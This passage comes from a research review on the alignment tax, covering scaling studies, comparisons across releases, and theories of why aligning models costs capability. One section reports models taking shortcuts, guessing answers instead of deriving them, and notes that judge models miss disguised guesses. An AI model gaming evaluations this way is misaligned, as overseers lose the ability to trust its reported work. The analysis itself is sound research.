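| Sycophancy | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | Not tested |

Under the preregistered rule, scaling helps if the exponent's whole interval is below 0.9. False answers and risky dispositions meet this condition in both series. Correcting risky dispositions in Qwen2.5 took about 11 times as much computing for a model 144 times as large. For sycophancy, the burden seemed to jump at 72 billion parameters in one run, but two further runs did not repeat the jump. Including them lowers the exponent to 0.83, but the estimate is still too uncertain to classify.

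The result for false answers is weaker than it looks because the largest Qwen2.5 model started close to the target. Before any correction, the share of false answers was 53 per cent in the smallest model and 12 per cent in the largest, only two points above the target. When Canale instead required each model to halve its initial rate, the exponent was 0.57, and its interval reached 1.00. The initial rate of risky dispositions was between 37 and 48 per cent at every size, so differences in starting rate can't explain the exponent for risky dispositions.

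Most of the advantage of scale also comes from the small end of the range. When the fits include only models with at least 7 billion parameters, the exponents are 0.63 for false answers and 0.59 for dispositions. In curved fits, the local slopes at 72 billion parameters are 1.15 for false answers and 0.99 for dispositions, though the interval for false answers runs from 0.04 to 2.34. A sum of power laws with different exponents bends upwards in this way. For the largest models tested, alignment may only be keeping pace with the budget. In Qwen3, the result for dispositions depends heavily on the smallest model. Without it, the exponent rises to 0.85, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.20.

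These exponents measure training effort rather than lost capability, and a model that needs more training doesn't necessarily lose more capability. Canale recorded one measure of capability, accuracy on 500 MMLU questions, but used it as a pass-or-fail check. A model met the target only if its accuracy had dropped by no more than two points.

In the runs that Canale plotted, only the smallest Qwen2.5 model lost capability while it was corrected. The smallest Qwen3 model also lost capability, and it never met either target. Both generations therefore had losses at around half a billion parameters and little or none above that. This agrees with the direction of the early sweeps, but the losses occurred at a far smaller size than Bai and colleagues' 10 billion parameters. A two-point limit on a general knowledge test could miss losses in difficult reasoning, and LoRA tends to preserve capability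 better than full fine-tuning.

Canale's other study reanalysed published data on text classifiers with between 7.6 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The computing needed to train a spam classifier to resist attacks grew as N^0.60. This study also checked capability by setting a two-point limit on lost accuracy, so an exponent for the capability cost can't be estimated from the data.

### Amin's transition in base models

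Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, describes an alignment tax that turns into a bonus at a critical size. The study covers 63 base models from 16 families and compares HellaSwag, which it treats as a measure of reasoning, with TruthfulQA. For two neighbouring sizes in the same family, Amin calculates:

coupling = change in TruthfulQA score / change in HellaSwag score

A negative coupling means that the larger model was better at HellaSwag but less truthful. In most families, the coupling was negative among small models and positive among large ones.

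The critical size that Amin emphasises, about 3.5 billion parameters, is for one model family, Pythia. In other families it ranges from 0.12 billion for OPT to 7 billion for Falcon, and the Phi and Qwen3 models showed no negative phase. The Pythia estimate has a 95 per cent interval of 2.9 to 13.4 billion, and the largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, so the critical size may be larger than any Pythia model. Amin also reports a correlation of −0.989 between the two scores across all eight Pythia models. Two of the eight are larger than 3.5 billion, and a clear reversal in those two would have weakened the correlation.

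The choice of benchmarks makes a negative phase likely. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and it was designed so that larger models would do worse. A small model may not have learned a misconception well enough to repeat it. Larger models are better at continuing ordinary text, which HellaSwag tests, but they also learn more misconceptions. Amin found the negative coupling only in pairs that included TruthfulQA. HellaSwag scores rose together with scores on tests of science, common sense and general knowledge at nearly every size.

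Amin argues that the conflict comes from narrow models, because it disappears when both scores are divided by the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. But this division would produce a positive correlation in almost any family. In a hypothetical pair of models, the second is eight times as wide as the first, and HellaSwag rises from 30 to 60 while TruthfulQA falls from 45 to 35. Dividing by width relative to the first model reduces the second model's scores to 7.5 and 4.4, so both scores now fall. Amin acknowledges that the method can create a spurious correlation and offers a separate test, in which a wider output layer raised an internal measure of coupling in Pythia-1B, but that test doesn't show that the wider layer improved either benchmark score.

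The larger problem is that nobody had tried to align these base models. Amin found the coupling by comparing different models without intervening on any of them, so it doesn't measure a capability cost. In the study's one intervention, Amin added a direction associated with truthful answers to the internal activity of three Pythia models. This changed 60 per cent of outputs in the smallest model and 20 per cent in the largest, but Amin gives no capability scores from before and after.

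Amin also compares two Qwen generations, using a different, internal measure of coupling, which is the similarity between a model's average activity on reasoning prompts and on truthfulness prompts. Coupling was 0.025 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.830 for Qwen3-1.7B, and Amin concludes that better-chosen training data eliminated the tax between generations. However, Qwen2.5-3B had already scored 0.830, so the low figure may be peculiar to Qwen2.5-1.5B. Amin concedes that other training changes could explain the difference.

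Canale's pilot includes Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model that Amin places deepest in the tax phase. Training it to give fewer false answers on TruthfulQA didn't cause the loss of general knowledge seen in the 0.5-billion-parameter model. Amin's internal measure therefore didn't correspond to a loss of capability in the one case that both studies cover.

### Predicting what people do

A capability cost that grows with model size appears when models predict people's choices in games. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with aligned versions from the same developers. Each model read the record of a game so far and gave a probability for the human player's next choice, such as whether to accept an offer. The games were bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and two repeated games with fixed payoffs. The score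 was the correlation between these probabilities and 10,050 real decisions.

The base model predicted people better than the aligned model did in 213 of 235 comparisons. The table gives its median advantage in correlation for the smallest and largest groups of models.

| Game | Below 3 billion parameters | 14 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Negotiation | 0.35 | 0.43 |
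| Repeated games with fixed payoffs | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Prompt format doesn't explain the gap, because base models still won about five times as often when both versions received identical prompts. Nor did it help to ask explicitly for a prediction of what a human would do. Shapira and colleagues think that preference training makes models expect the behaviour people approve of. In theory, this kind of training turns the original probability π₀(x) of an answer x into

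π(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(r(x) / β)

where r is the reward and β limits how far the model may move. Suppose a base model gives a 40 per cent chance that a player will spitefully reject an offer. If acceptance earns one more unit of reward and β is 0.5, the trained model puts the chance at 8 per cent. A larger base model has probably learned more about how people retaliate and bluff, so it would have more to lose.

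The effect reverses in simpler situations. Aligned models were better at predicting one-off games, by 57 pairs to 14, and choices between lotteries, by 62 to 28. They also did better on the first round of the longer games. General forgetting would have made these predictions worse too.

The effect's growth with model size is less certain than the effect itself. The size groups pool models from many families, and developers may give their largest models more preference training, in which case the extra training would explain the trend. The study also used only open-weight models, and Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the effect continues at much larger scale. But the study does show that the cost can fall in coding or school science without falling everywhere.

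### From one release to the next

The relationship between model size and capability loss can change from one release to the next, in both slope and overall level. Suppose an intervention lowers benchmark scores by 8 × N^−0.4 points in an older series and 12 × N^−0.4 points in a newer one, where N is the number of parameters in billions. In this invented example, the loss falls from 8 points at 1 billion parameters to 2 at 32 billion in the older series, and from 12 to 3 in the newer one. The loss shrinks by three quarters in both series, but it is 50% larger in the newer one at every size. A company that moves from the old 1-billion-parameter model to the new 32-billion one would see its loss fall from 8 points to 3, and might wrongly conclude that newer models lose less than older ones of the same size.

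Canale's replication comes closest to testing whether the slope stays the same across model generations. On models of up to 14 billion parameters, the exponents for false answers were −0.41 in Qwen2.5 and −0.53 in Qwen3, and those for dispositions were 0.43 and 0.30. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, but the interval for the false-answer difference runs from −0.81 to 0.58, so a large change is still possible. Both exponents describe training effort, and even if they were identical across generations, the level of the curve could still differ.

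Size sweeps also leave out other changes between generations. Askell and colleagues pretrained every model on the same amount of text, and Bethune and colleagues used 100 tokens per parameter throughout. Neither study tested the effect of training a model of the same size on far more text, which is a common way to improve small models. A model that has stored more knowledge in the same number of weights might have less room for new behaviour, or it might learn that behaviour from fewer examples.

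Models of different sizes within one release can also differ in how they were trained. Qwen3-8B was trained to imitate larger models and Qwen3-32B was not, so any comparison of the two, including the one in the format experiments, mixes the effect of size with that of training.

For many recent models, it isn't clear which size to use, because they are mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters and uses about 22 billion per token. The formula above for the older series would predict a loss of 0.9 points from the total parameter count and 2.3 points from the active count.

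## Comparisons across successive releases

To learn whether the capability cost changes between generations, a researcher would have to apply the same controllability intervention to successive releases, bring each to the same level of obedience, and measure its capability before and after. No published study appears to do this. In the closest studies, the intervention changes with every release, the researchers measure only obedience or only capability, or there is no intervention.

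### One instruction given to several releases

The closest comparison is by Lee and colleagues, who tested their requests for JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on two successive small models from OpenAI, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, as well as on open-weight models. In one condition they only asked for the format. In the other, software also blocked any token that would break the format. The table gives the points lost relative to free-form answers, averaged over the four formats. Negative numbers are gains.

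| Test | GPT-5-nano, requested | GPT-5.4-nano, requested | GPT-5-nano, enforced | GPT-5.4-nano, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 2.8 | 1.4 | 8.6 | 10.6 |
| MATH-500 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 23.7 |
| ZebraLogic | 11.0 | −10.4 | 14.6 | 13.3 |
| Average | 5.2 | −2.5 | 8.0 | 15.9 |

Requesting a template lowered average performance in the older model but raised it in the newer one, while the average loss from enforcing a template doubled. Both changes have narrow causes. The first comes almost entirely from the logic puzzles, where a template with a separate field for reasoning seems to help the newer model work through the clues. The effect of requesting a template hardly changed on science and mathematics.

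GPT-5.4-nano's loss comes mostly from XML and LaTeX in mathematics. With XML enforced, GPT-5-nano solved 86.7 per cent of the problems and GPT-5.4-nano only 29.5 per cent, because the newer model often filled the answer field with a placeholder instead of doing the calculation. With JSON enforced, GPT-5.4-nano gained 1.5 points on average, while GPT-5-nano lost 3.3. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained GPT-5.4-nano on structured output mainly in JSON.

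Enforcing the format comes closer to holding obedience constant, because neither model can easily produce an invalid answer. The cost rose in this better-matched comparison, but for a reason that seems specific to one model. Some researchers also doubt that format requests do much harm. *Capacity, Not Format* cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), who are neither of the Huang groups cited earlier, measured the other side of the trade-off in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* They scored emotional-support conversations from 1 to 10 on nine qualities, including restraint, which meant not rushing to advise someone who wants to be heard. They ran each model first with an ordinary support prompt, then with an added instruction to listen and give advice only if asked.

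| OpenAI release | Restraint by default | Restraint when instructed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.13 | 8.33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.27 | 9.02 |
| GPT-5 | 5.91 | 9.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.53 | 9.63 |

With the instruction, all four models scored fairly similarly, despite very different default scores. GPT-5's low default score was easy to miss because its average over all nine qualities was only about 0.3 points below GPT-4.1's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged these tests, and two judges from other developers found less than half as much improvement in GPT-5 as it did.

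Huang and colleagues report only the restraint score for the instructed runs, so it is unclear whether a model that stopped offering advice also got worse at other things, such as remembering what the user told it. Running a few capability tests on the same models with the instruction in place would have measured this on a small scale.

### Gaps without a fixed intervention

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) studied the longest series of releases. They collected transcripts of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants and tested how well models predict each person's next response. Like Shapira and colleagues, who used games, they found that base models usually predict responses better than the assistants made from them. They then compared four generations of Qwen. The table gives the base model's advantage as an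 effect size, the difference between the two models' scores divided by the standard deviation.

| Generation | Advantage of the base model |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Binz and colleagues describe the capability loss as a form of alignment tax, and it rose with each release. But Alibaba also changed the post-training recipe each time. The largest increase came with Qwen3, whose recipe added long reasoning and a switch between two modes, so the assistant differed from its base model in more ways. Nobody measured how much more controllable each recipe made the model. If Qwen3's training increased controllability much more than Qwen2's did, the capability lost per unit of controllability could have fallen even as the total loss grew.

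The base models also became better at predicting people with each generation, so the gap could have widened even if the assistants improved too, only more slowly. The loss seems avoidable, since fine-tuning a model on part of the transcripts improved its predictions in experiments it had not trained on, by an effect size of 0.28.

A gap can also stay the same size while models otherwise improve. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of 15 words and a simple condition, such as containing a double letter. In one version of the task the model judged each word separately, and in the other it listed all the words that met the condition. The score, F1, is high only if the model finds most of the right words and includes few wrong ones.

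Between Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B, the judging score rose from 0.761 to 0.795 and the listing score from 0.475 to 0.497. The gap between them went from 0.286 to 0.298, a change well within the margin of error. Both scores measure skills without any intervention, so the gap is not a capability cost. The comparison is still a useful warning, because someone who saw only that both scores rose might expect the newer model to have closed the gap.

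Chen and colleagues also show why comparisons between generations need models of the same size. When they asked models to judge whether programs were correct, the newer Qwen3 scored 0.800 at 14 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 scored 0.742. But Qwen3-32B scored 0.783 and Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.895, so comparing the largest model tested from each generation would suggest that Qwen had got worse.

The result also depends on reasoning, which was off for all those scores. When Chen and colleagues turned it on for GPT-5.1, the gap on the word lists shrank from 0.259 to 0.008. If one release answers directly by default and its successor reasons, a reader comparing them at default settings could attribute to the new weights an improvement that the old model might also have shown with reasoning on.

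### Shortcuts and safety from version to version

Controllability does not improve steadily between releases. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied a fault that ordinary accuracy scores reward, in which a model gets the right answer but skips the derivation the problem was meant to test. For example, a model asked to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product estimated their size and tried nearby numbers until one combination worked.

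Successive versions in three lines of language models attempted 289 hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. For each line, a language model from outside it judged which solutions relied on shortcuts.

| Line | Versions | Solutions with shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | 49.5%, 39.1%, 37.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.5, 3, 3.1 | 20.7%, 14.9%, 13.4% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 50.3%, 43.2%, 20.4%, 35.2% |

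Shortcuts became rarer with each release in every model line, except that Claude Opus 4.8 used them much more than Opus 4.7 and also got fewer answers right. This increase in shortcuts appeared with every judge Ren and colleagues tried. The changes between the last two releases in the GPT and Gemini lines are far less certain, since they amount to about six problems and four problems, respectively. Different judges scored different lines, so levels of shortcut use can't be compared between lines.

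Part of the decline may also come from shortcuts that the judges missed. Ren and colleagues used a panel of three models for their main results, and it missed 39 per cent of the shortcuts that human experts had confirmed, often because the text looked like a derivation. If newer models write more convincing derivations around their guesses, the panel could miss more of their shortcuts.

The prompt for these tests did not mention shortcuts, so the differences between versions reflect default behaviour rather than obedience to an instruction. Ren and colleagues also wrote prompts that forbid shortcuts and let the model decline a problem, but tried them on only one version from each line. The strictest prompt requires the model to state its plan first and mark each key step as derived or guessed.

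| Model | Accuracy | Solutions with shortcuts | Correct without a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.5 → 18.5 | 32.7 → 5.7 | 19.6 → 18.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.0 → 34.8 | 18.2 → 6.0 | 41.2 → 33.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.0 → 46.7 | 16.1 → 9.2 | 43.2 → 42.6 |

The size of the capability loss depends on how capability is measured. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell five points, but its share of properly derived answers fell only about one point. Claude Opus 4.7 lost a good deal on both measures because it declined almost a quarter of the problems. This difference between measures would complicate a comparison between versions, because a model that rarely takes shortcuts has less accuracy to lose when a prompt forbids them. The measured loss could therefore shrink from one version to the next even if the prompt interfered with properly derived answers as much as before.

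Safety has also changed unevenly across releases. *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 was less safe than both Gemma 2 and Gemma 4. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that safety worsened between two rounds of releases in the GPT and Claude lines but improved in Pixtral and Qwen. In a study that trains each release to a fixed safety target, a newer model would therefore sometimes start further from the target than its predecessor.

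### A comparison group that kept improving

Huang and colleagues also withdrew a finding from an earlier version of their study, that training a model to reason makes it less restrained. They had based it on reasoning models scoring lower on restraint than chat models, with o3 2.21 points below GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-R1 1.92 points below DeepSeek-V3.2. But each pair consists of two different models, so the gaps may have causes other than reasoning training.

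The researchers then tested 11 models on the same conversations with reasoning on and off. Restraint did not fall significantly in any of them and rose significantly in three. The average change was +0.17 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.17 to +0.57, and the researchers retracted the claim.

The earlier pattern came partly from the models' release dates. Huang and colleagues had compared o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, with GPT-4 Turbo, a chat model from about the same period. On average over the nine qualities, o1 was 0.85 points better. They had compared o3 and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025, with much newer chat models, and the two reasoning models were 0.81 points worse. Chat models had improved a great deal in between. Even if reasoning had no effect on the score, a reasoning model with a score of 8 would score higher than a 2024 chat model with a 7 and lower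 than a 2026 chat model with a 9.

If a researcher compares a safety-trained model from last year with an ordinary model from this year, the difference in capability includes a year of general progress, which is easy to mistake for part of the capability cost of safety training.

Like the other comparisons of reasoning on and off, the new test can't detect any harm that reasoning training has done to the weights. Huang and colleagues were right to withdraw the old claim, because the evidence for it was confounded, but the part about training could still be true.

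### The missing experiment

Canale wrote a protocol for measuring how alignment effort changes with model size, and most of it would work equally well for successive releases. It starts every model from its base checkpoint so that the developer's post-training doesn't affect the comparison. Alibaba's Qwen line is probably the best candidate, because Qwen1.5, Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 all include a base model of similar size, between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

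The experiment could go as follows:

1. Score each base model on obedience and on several capability tests, with worked examples in the prompt.
2. Train separate copies of each model with one recipe on 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 examples of instructions with constraints.
3. Train a second set of copies on the same questions without the constraints.
4. Score every copy on obedience and capability, using constraints that did not appear in training.
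5. For each release, estimate capability at the point where obedience reaches the target, and subtract it from the capability of the matching copy from step 3.
6. Repeat all the training with at least three random seeds.

Suppose one release obeys 74 per cent of instructions after training on 1,000 examples and 86 per cent after 3,000, while its mathematics score falls from 61 to 58. At a target of 80 per cent, halfway between the two, its mathematics score would be about 59.5. If copies trained without constraints score 62 after similar amounts of training, the capability cost is 2.5 points. The comparison uses these copies because any further training can change a model's abilities, even if it doesn't teach obedience.

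Testing five releases with five amounts of data, two kinds of training and three seeds requires 150 runs. These need a lot of evaluation, but each run is small, much like the ten-minute safety training in the *Safety Tax* experiments.

A study needs several capability tests because a loss in predicting people could grow while a loss in mathematics shrinks, and an average would hide both changes. It should also use more than one obedience target, including one above the best model's starting score. The number of problems and seeds it needs depends on the size of the trend it is meant to detect.

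Using the same training recipe on every release can make the comparison unfair, because a learning rate that suits Qwen2.5 may be too high for Qwen3.5. Researchers should choose the learning rate for each release by the same search, without looking at the capability tests. Running both an old recipe and a recent one on every release would also show how much of any decline in capability cost comes from better methods.

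Newer base models complicate comparisons across releases. Developers now include many worked solutions and instructions in pretraining data, which may be why the base model in Sheikh's experiments could already solve most of the competition problems. Some of the training that used to happen after pretraining may therefore now happen during it, and a comparison that starts from the base model would miss any resulting loss of capability. Canale adds that a newer model is more likely to have seen a public benchmark during training, so comparisons need freshly written problems. Canale also notes that a judge of fixed ability may catch a smaller share of a stronger model's failures, which would make newer releases seem to reach the target sooner than they do. Using constraints that a program can check avoids this judging problem.

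Developers rarely publish enough to repeat the experiment on their own training recipes. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) notes that few open models are available at each stage of post-training. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception, available at four stages in two sizes.

### Choosing the horizontal axis

The results would form a graph with the capability cost on the vertical axis. Canale suggests parameter count, training compute or a capability score for the horizontal axis. Successive releases could also be plotted by release date.

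Release date is the natural choice for predicting how much capability next year's models will lose to controllability. It requires no estimates and works for closed models. But using it assumes that every month brings equal progress, whatever the developer did, and it doesn't show why the loss changed.

Parameter count is a poor variable for comparing releases here, because the experiment deliberately holds it nearly constant. It also doesn't reflect much of what changes between releases. Among 15 Qwen models, Huang and colleagues found that the quality of emotional support had a rank correlation of 0.80 with model generation but only 0.57 with parameter count.

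Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens and Qwen3 on 36 trillion, so the two 14-billion-parameter models took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ and 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. Plotting results against compute instead of parameter count would therefore place the two models a factor of two apart. Compute does not account for better data or better training methods, and when a model learned from a larger one, it is unclear how much of the larger model's compute to include.

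A capability index, like the one Ho and colleagues fitted to many benchmarks, includes improvements from every source, so it is the best choice for testing whether more capable models lose less capability. The index must exclude the tests used to measure the loss. Otherwise, an unusually high starting score on one of them would raise both the model's index score and its apparent loss. Researchers would also have to score the base models themselves, since published indices mostly rate finished assistants.

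Claude Opus 4.8 shows how much it can matter whether models are ordered by release date or by accuracy. It is the newest model in its line, and it reversed the earlier trend by taking more shortcuts. But it is less accurate than Opus 4.7, and Ren and colleagues found that weaker models generally take more shortcuts, so some of the reversal would fit the usual pattern if the models were ordered by accuracy. Accuracy doesn't explain all of it, because on their main set of problems Opus 4.8 took slightly more shortcuts than GPT-5.2, which got far fewer answers right.

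### What closed models prevent

Outside researchers can't run this experiment on GPT, Claude or Gemini because the developers don't release the base weights. Without those weights, researchers can't measure how much capability the original post-training removed or replace it with a common recipe. Model sizes and training compute are also mostly secret, so date and a capability index are the only possible axes for comparison.

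Even prompts are hard to test under equal conditions across models. Chen and colleagues had to leave out Gemini 3 because its interface doesn't let users turn off reasoning. Lee and colleagues could enforce all four formats on OpenAI's models but only JSON on Claude and Grok. It is also hard to tell why a closed model does well. The newer closed models in the format experiments lost little or no performance when asked to use a format, but Lee and colleagues could not tell whether this came from deliberate training on structured output, broader post-training or scale.

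Outsiders can still give the same instruction to every available version and record obedience and accuracy. The prompts against shortcuts, the judges and the problems already exist. Using them to test all four versions of Claude Opus would give the first such series for a leading closed model, as long as Anthropic keeps the older versions available.

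## Theories of why the cost would shrink, persist or grow

Without measurements across releases, expectations about the next generation depend partly on theories of where the capability cost comes from. One theory is that it comes from crowding inside the model, which a wider model should reduce. Another is that it comes from rewards that don't take instructions into account, which developers could fix at any model size. According to a theorem about trends, even a correct measurement on small models may be misleading about larger ones, because the parts of a total can grow at different rates.

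### Safety and capability as directions

At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. The list is a point in a space with d dimensions, and training that changes the model's behaviour moves the point. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, assumes that moving it in one direction, v, makes the model safer, and that moving it in another, c, makes the model better at some task. Both v and c are arrows of length 1. If safety training moves the point by δ, the effects are:

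safety gain ΔS = v · δ

capability change ΔC = c · δ

Each dot product measures how far δ goes in that direction, and it is negative if δ goes backwards.

RLHF usually penalises a model for straying from its original behaviour, so Young limits the length of δ to a budget B. The trade-off then depends on the angle α between v and c. To find the largest safety gain for a given ΔC, split v into a part along c and a part along u, a direction at right angles to c:

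v = c cos α + u sin α

Moving by ΔC along c and by y along u gives a safety gain of ΔC cos α + y sin α. By Pythagoras's theorem, ΔC² + y² cannot exceed B², so y is at most √(B² − ΔC²). Substituting this value gives Young's Pareto frontier:

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

If v and c are at right angles, the whole budget can go to safety with no change in capability.

Young defines the tax rate, τ, as the squared length of v's projection onto the space that the capability directions span. For a single capability, τ is cos² α. If capability is held fixed, the maximum safety gain is B√(1 − τ). At a tax rate of 0.36, for example, this is 80 per cent of the maximum gain without that restriction.

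### A tax rate without a sign

The sign of cos α distinguishes a tax from a bonus, and squaring removes it. The table uses the frontier with a budget of 1, so the largest possible safety gain is 1 in every row.

| cos α | Tax rate | Safety gain with capability held fixed | Capability change at the largest safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.6 | 0.36 | 0.8 | −0.6 |

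The top and bottom rows have the same tax rate, but maximising safety raises capability in one and lowers it in the other.

When α, the angle between the safety and capability directions, is 0, the frontier becomes ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. Young nevertheless describes the trade-off at α = 0 as "linear and unavoidable", and holds that at a tax rate of 1 any safety gain requires a loss of capability. The loss is unavoidable only at 180 degrees, where ΔS = −ΔC. The second version of the paper, dated 3 March 2026, has the same equations and no experiments. In its "Negative tax" result, a capability improvement that points towards safety adds to the safety gain, but the tax rate is still a square, so it cannot be negative.

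The tax rate measures how much safety a developer gives up by keeping capability exactly constant. Predicting whether a benchmark score will fall requires the signed cosine, cos α. When training pursues only safety, cos α is the change in capability per unit of safety gained, in the model's internal units, so a negative value means that capability falls.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the sign of this cosine in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*. They studied the reverse effect, in which reasoning training makes a model less safe, but the cosine is the same either way. In Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, they compared the direction separating refusal from compliance with the direction separating correct from incorrect solutions. The cosine was negative throughout the middle and later layers, with an average size of about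 0.13. Young's tax rate would then be about 0.017, and holding reasoning fixed would give up less than 1 per cent of the possible safety gain. Safety training that ignored reasoning would lose 0.13 units of reasoning for every unit of safety gained.

The models' behaviour only partly matched the geometry. Fine-tuning on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples raised the share of harmful requests that the 3B model fulfilled from 10.0 to 20.3 per cent, and the 7B model's share from 13.3 to 25.3 per cent. The layers most involved in refusing all moved away from safety in the 7B model. In the 3B model they moved in both directions, with an average shift of almost zero, yet harmful answers increased by nearly as much. Two runs on a 14B model, and one each on a Gemma and a Ministral model, did not reproduce the pattern in which safety fell while reasoning stayed intact.

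### What a wider model would change

Young's scaling law divides the tax rate into two parts:

τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d

The irreducible part, τ₀, comes from capabilities that overlap with safety because of the data, however wide the model is. Young suggests persuasive writing as an example, because it relies on the same understanding of a reader as manipulation does. The rest comes from m′ capabilities that are unrelated to safety and overlap with it only because the model represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

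The 1/d arises because the squares of a unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so in a random direction each square averages 1/d. The squared overlap between safety and one unrelated capability therefore also averages 1/d, and m′ unrelated capabilities contribute about m′/d. With 100 unrelated capabilities, doubling the width from 4,096 to 8,192 halves the remainder from 0.0244 to 0.0122, but if τ₀ is 0.05, the total falls only from 0.074 to 0.062.

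A wider model may also have more capabilities. If m′ doubles to 200 when the width doubles, the remainder stays at 0.0244. If m′ grows with the square root of the width, it reaches 141 and the remainder falls to 0.017. If m′ triples, the remainder rises to 0.037. The prediction therefore depends on how one counts capabilities, and it is unclear whether algebra, for example, counts as one or twenty.

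Young's formal error bound also holds only if m, the number of capabilities, multiplied by the largest chance overlap is less than 1. When features far outnumber dimensions, that overlap is at least about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. At a width of 4,096 this is 1/64, so 100 capabilities break the condition. The average of m′/d still holds for random directions.

The average tax rate on a single unrelated capability is 1/d, or 0.00024 at a width of 4,096, so estimating it for one benchmark doesn't require knowing m′. Random overlaps are positive as often as negative, so unrelated capabilities should gain as often as they lose, and their average signed cost should be zero at any width. Only the typical size of the gains and losses shrinks, in proportion to 1/√d, or by about 30 per cent each time the width doubles. The cosine of 0.13 that Zhu and colleagues found is six to eight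 times the typical size for random directions at those models' widths. Unless their method of extracting the directions produced this overlap, crowding alone is unlikely to explain it.

Some evidence from real models supports the 1/d pattern, though not for safety. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025), by a different group from the one behind EOPSA, examined four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters and found that the average squared overlap between the vectors for different tokens fell roughly in proportion to 1/d. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the geometric argument behind this result assumes the directions are spread about evenly through the space. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds, in a toy model, that the loss falls in proportion to 1/d only above a critical width, once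 the model represents every feature. Below that width, the loss depends only weakly on d.

The law predicts little about successive releases of the same size, which often have similar widths. Liu and colleagues note that even the growth from 70 to 700 billion parameters came mainly from adding layers. If width doesn't change, the tax rate could change only through m′ or τ₀, and new training data could raise or lower τ₀.

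Young proposes plotting the tax on each task against width, and expects it to shrink for arithmetic and translation but level off for persuasive writing and chemistry. The plot would test the account, which also fits several earlier experiments. Young concedes that this fit isn't evidence for the account, since any theory with an adjustable degree of overlap would fit those experiments too.

### Rewards that leave obedience undecided

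Xu attributes the problem to rewarding only correctness, which gives obedient and disobedient correct answers the same reward. Xu proves that if a model that is optimal under this reward could, at some point in its answer, take a step that is just as good for correctness and better for obedience, then it is not optimal under a reward that includes both. The model could become more obedient without becoming less accurate, so a trade-off measured after such training is weak evidence about the Pareto frontier.

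Giving obedient and disobedient correct answers the same reward doesn't by itself explain why obedience would fall. With a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model, as in preference training, training scales each answer's probability in proportion to exp(r/β), where r is its reward. The probabilities of obedient and disobedient correct answers therefore change by the same factor. If 30 per cent of a model's correct answers to a prompt were obedient before training, 30 per cent still are afterwards. Overall obedience on that prompt falls only if correct answers were already less obedient than wrong ones, perhaps because they were longer. Without the penalty, the proportion could drift either way. Xu suggests that obedience fell in the MathIF experiments because the model devotes its capacity to what earns a reward, but Xu's equations contain no limit on capacity.

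If obedience earns a bonus b, training multiplies the ratio of obedient to disobedient correct answers by exp(b/β). With b = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the factor is 7.4, and the obedient share of correct answers rises from 30 to 76 per cent. Accuracy stays the same if obedient answers are as likely to be correct as disobedient ones.

Obeying will make the model's answers less likely to be correct on some prompts. Without the penalty, the optimal model obeys only where b, the benefit of obeying, exceeds g, the accuracy it loses by obeying. In an invented set of prompts, g is zero for 60 per cent, 2 points for 30 per cent and 20 points for the remaining 10 per cent.

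| Bonus for obeying | Prompts obeyed | Average accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 60% | 0 points |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.6 points |
| 0.5 | 100% | 2.6 points |

A small bonus for obedience removes disobedience that had no benefit, but raising the bonus further starts to reduce accuracy. This fits the experiments with instruction rewards, in which obedience rose with little or no average loss in reasoning performance.

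Xu's main example of a successful tie-breaker is a method by Aggarwal and Welleck, who subtracted 0.0003 from the reward for each token by which a chain of thought missed its requested length. Their models learned to control length and were more accurate than a baseline with a hard token limit. But this penalty does more than break ties, because missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, as much as a 30-point fall in the chance of a correct answer.

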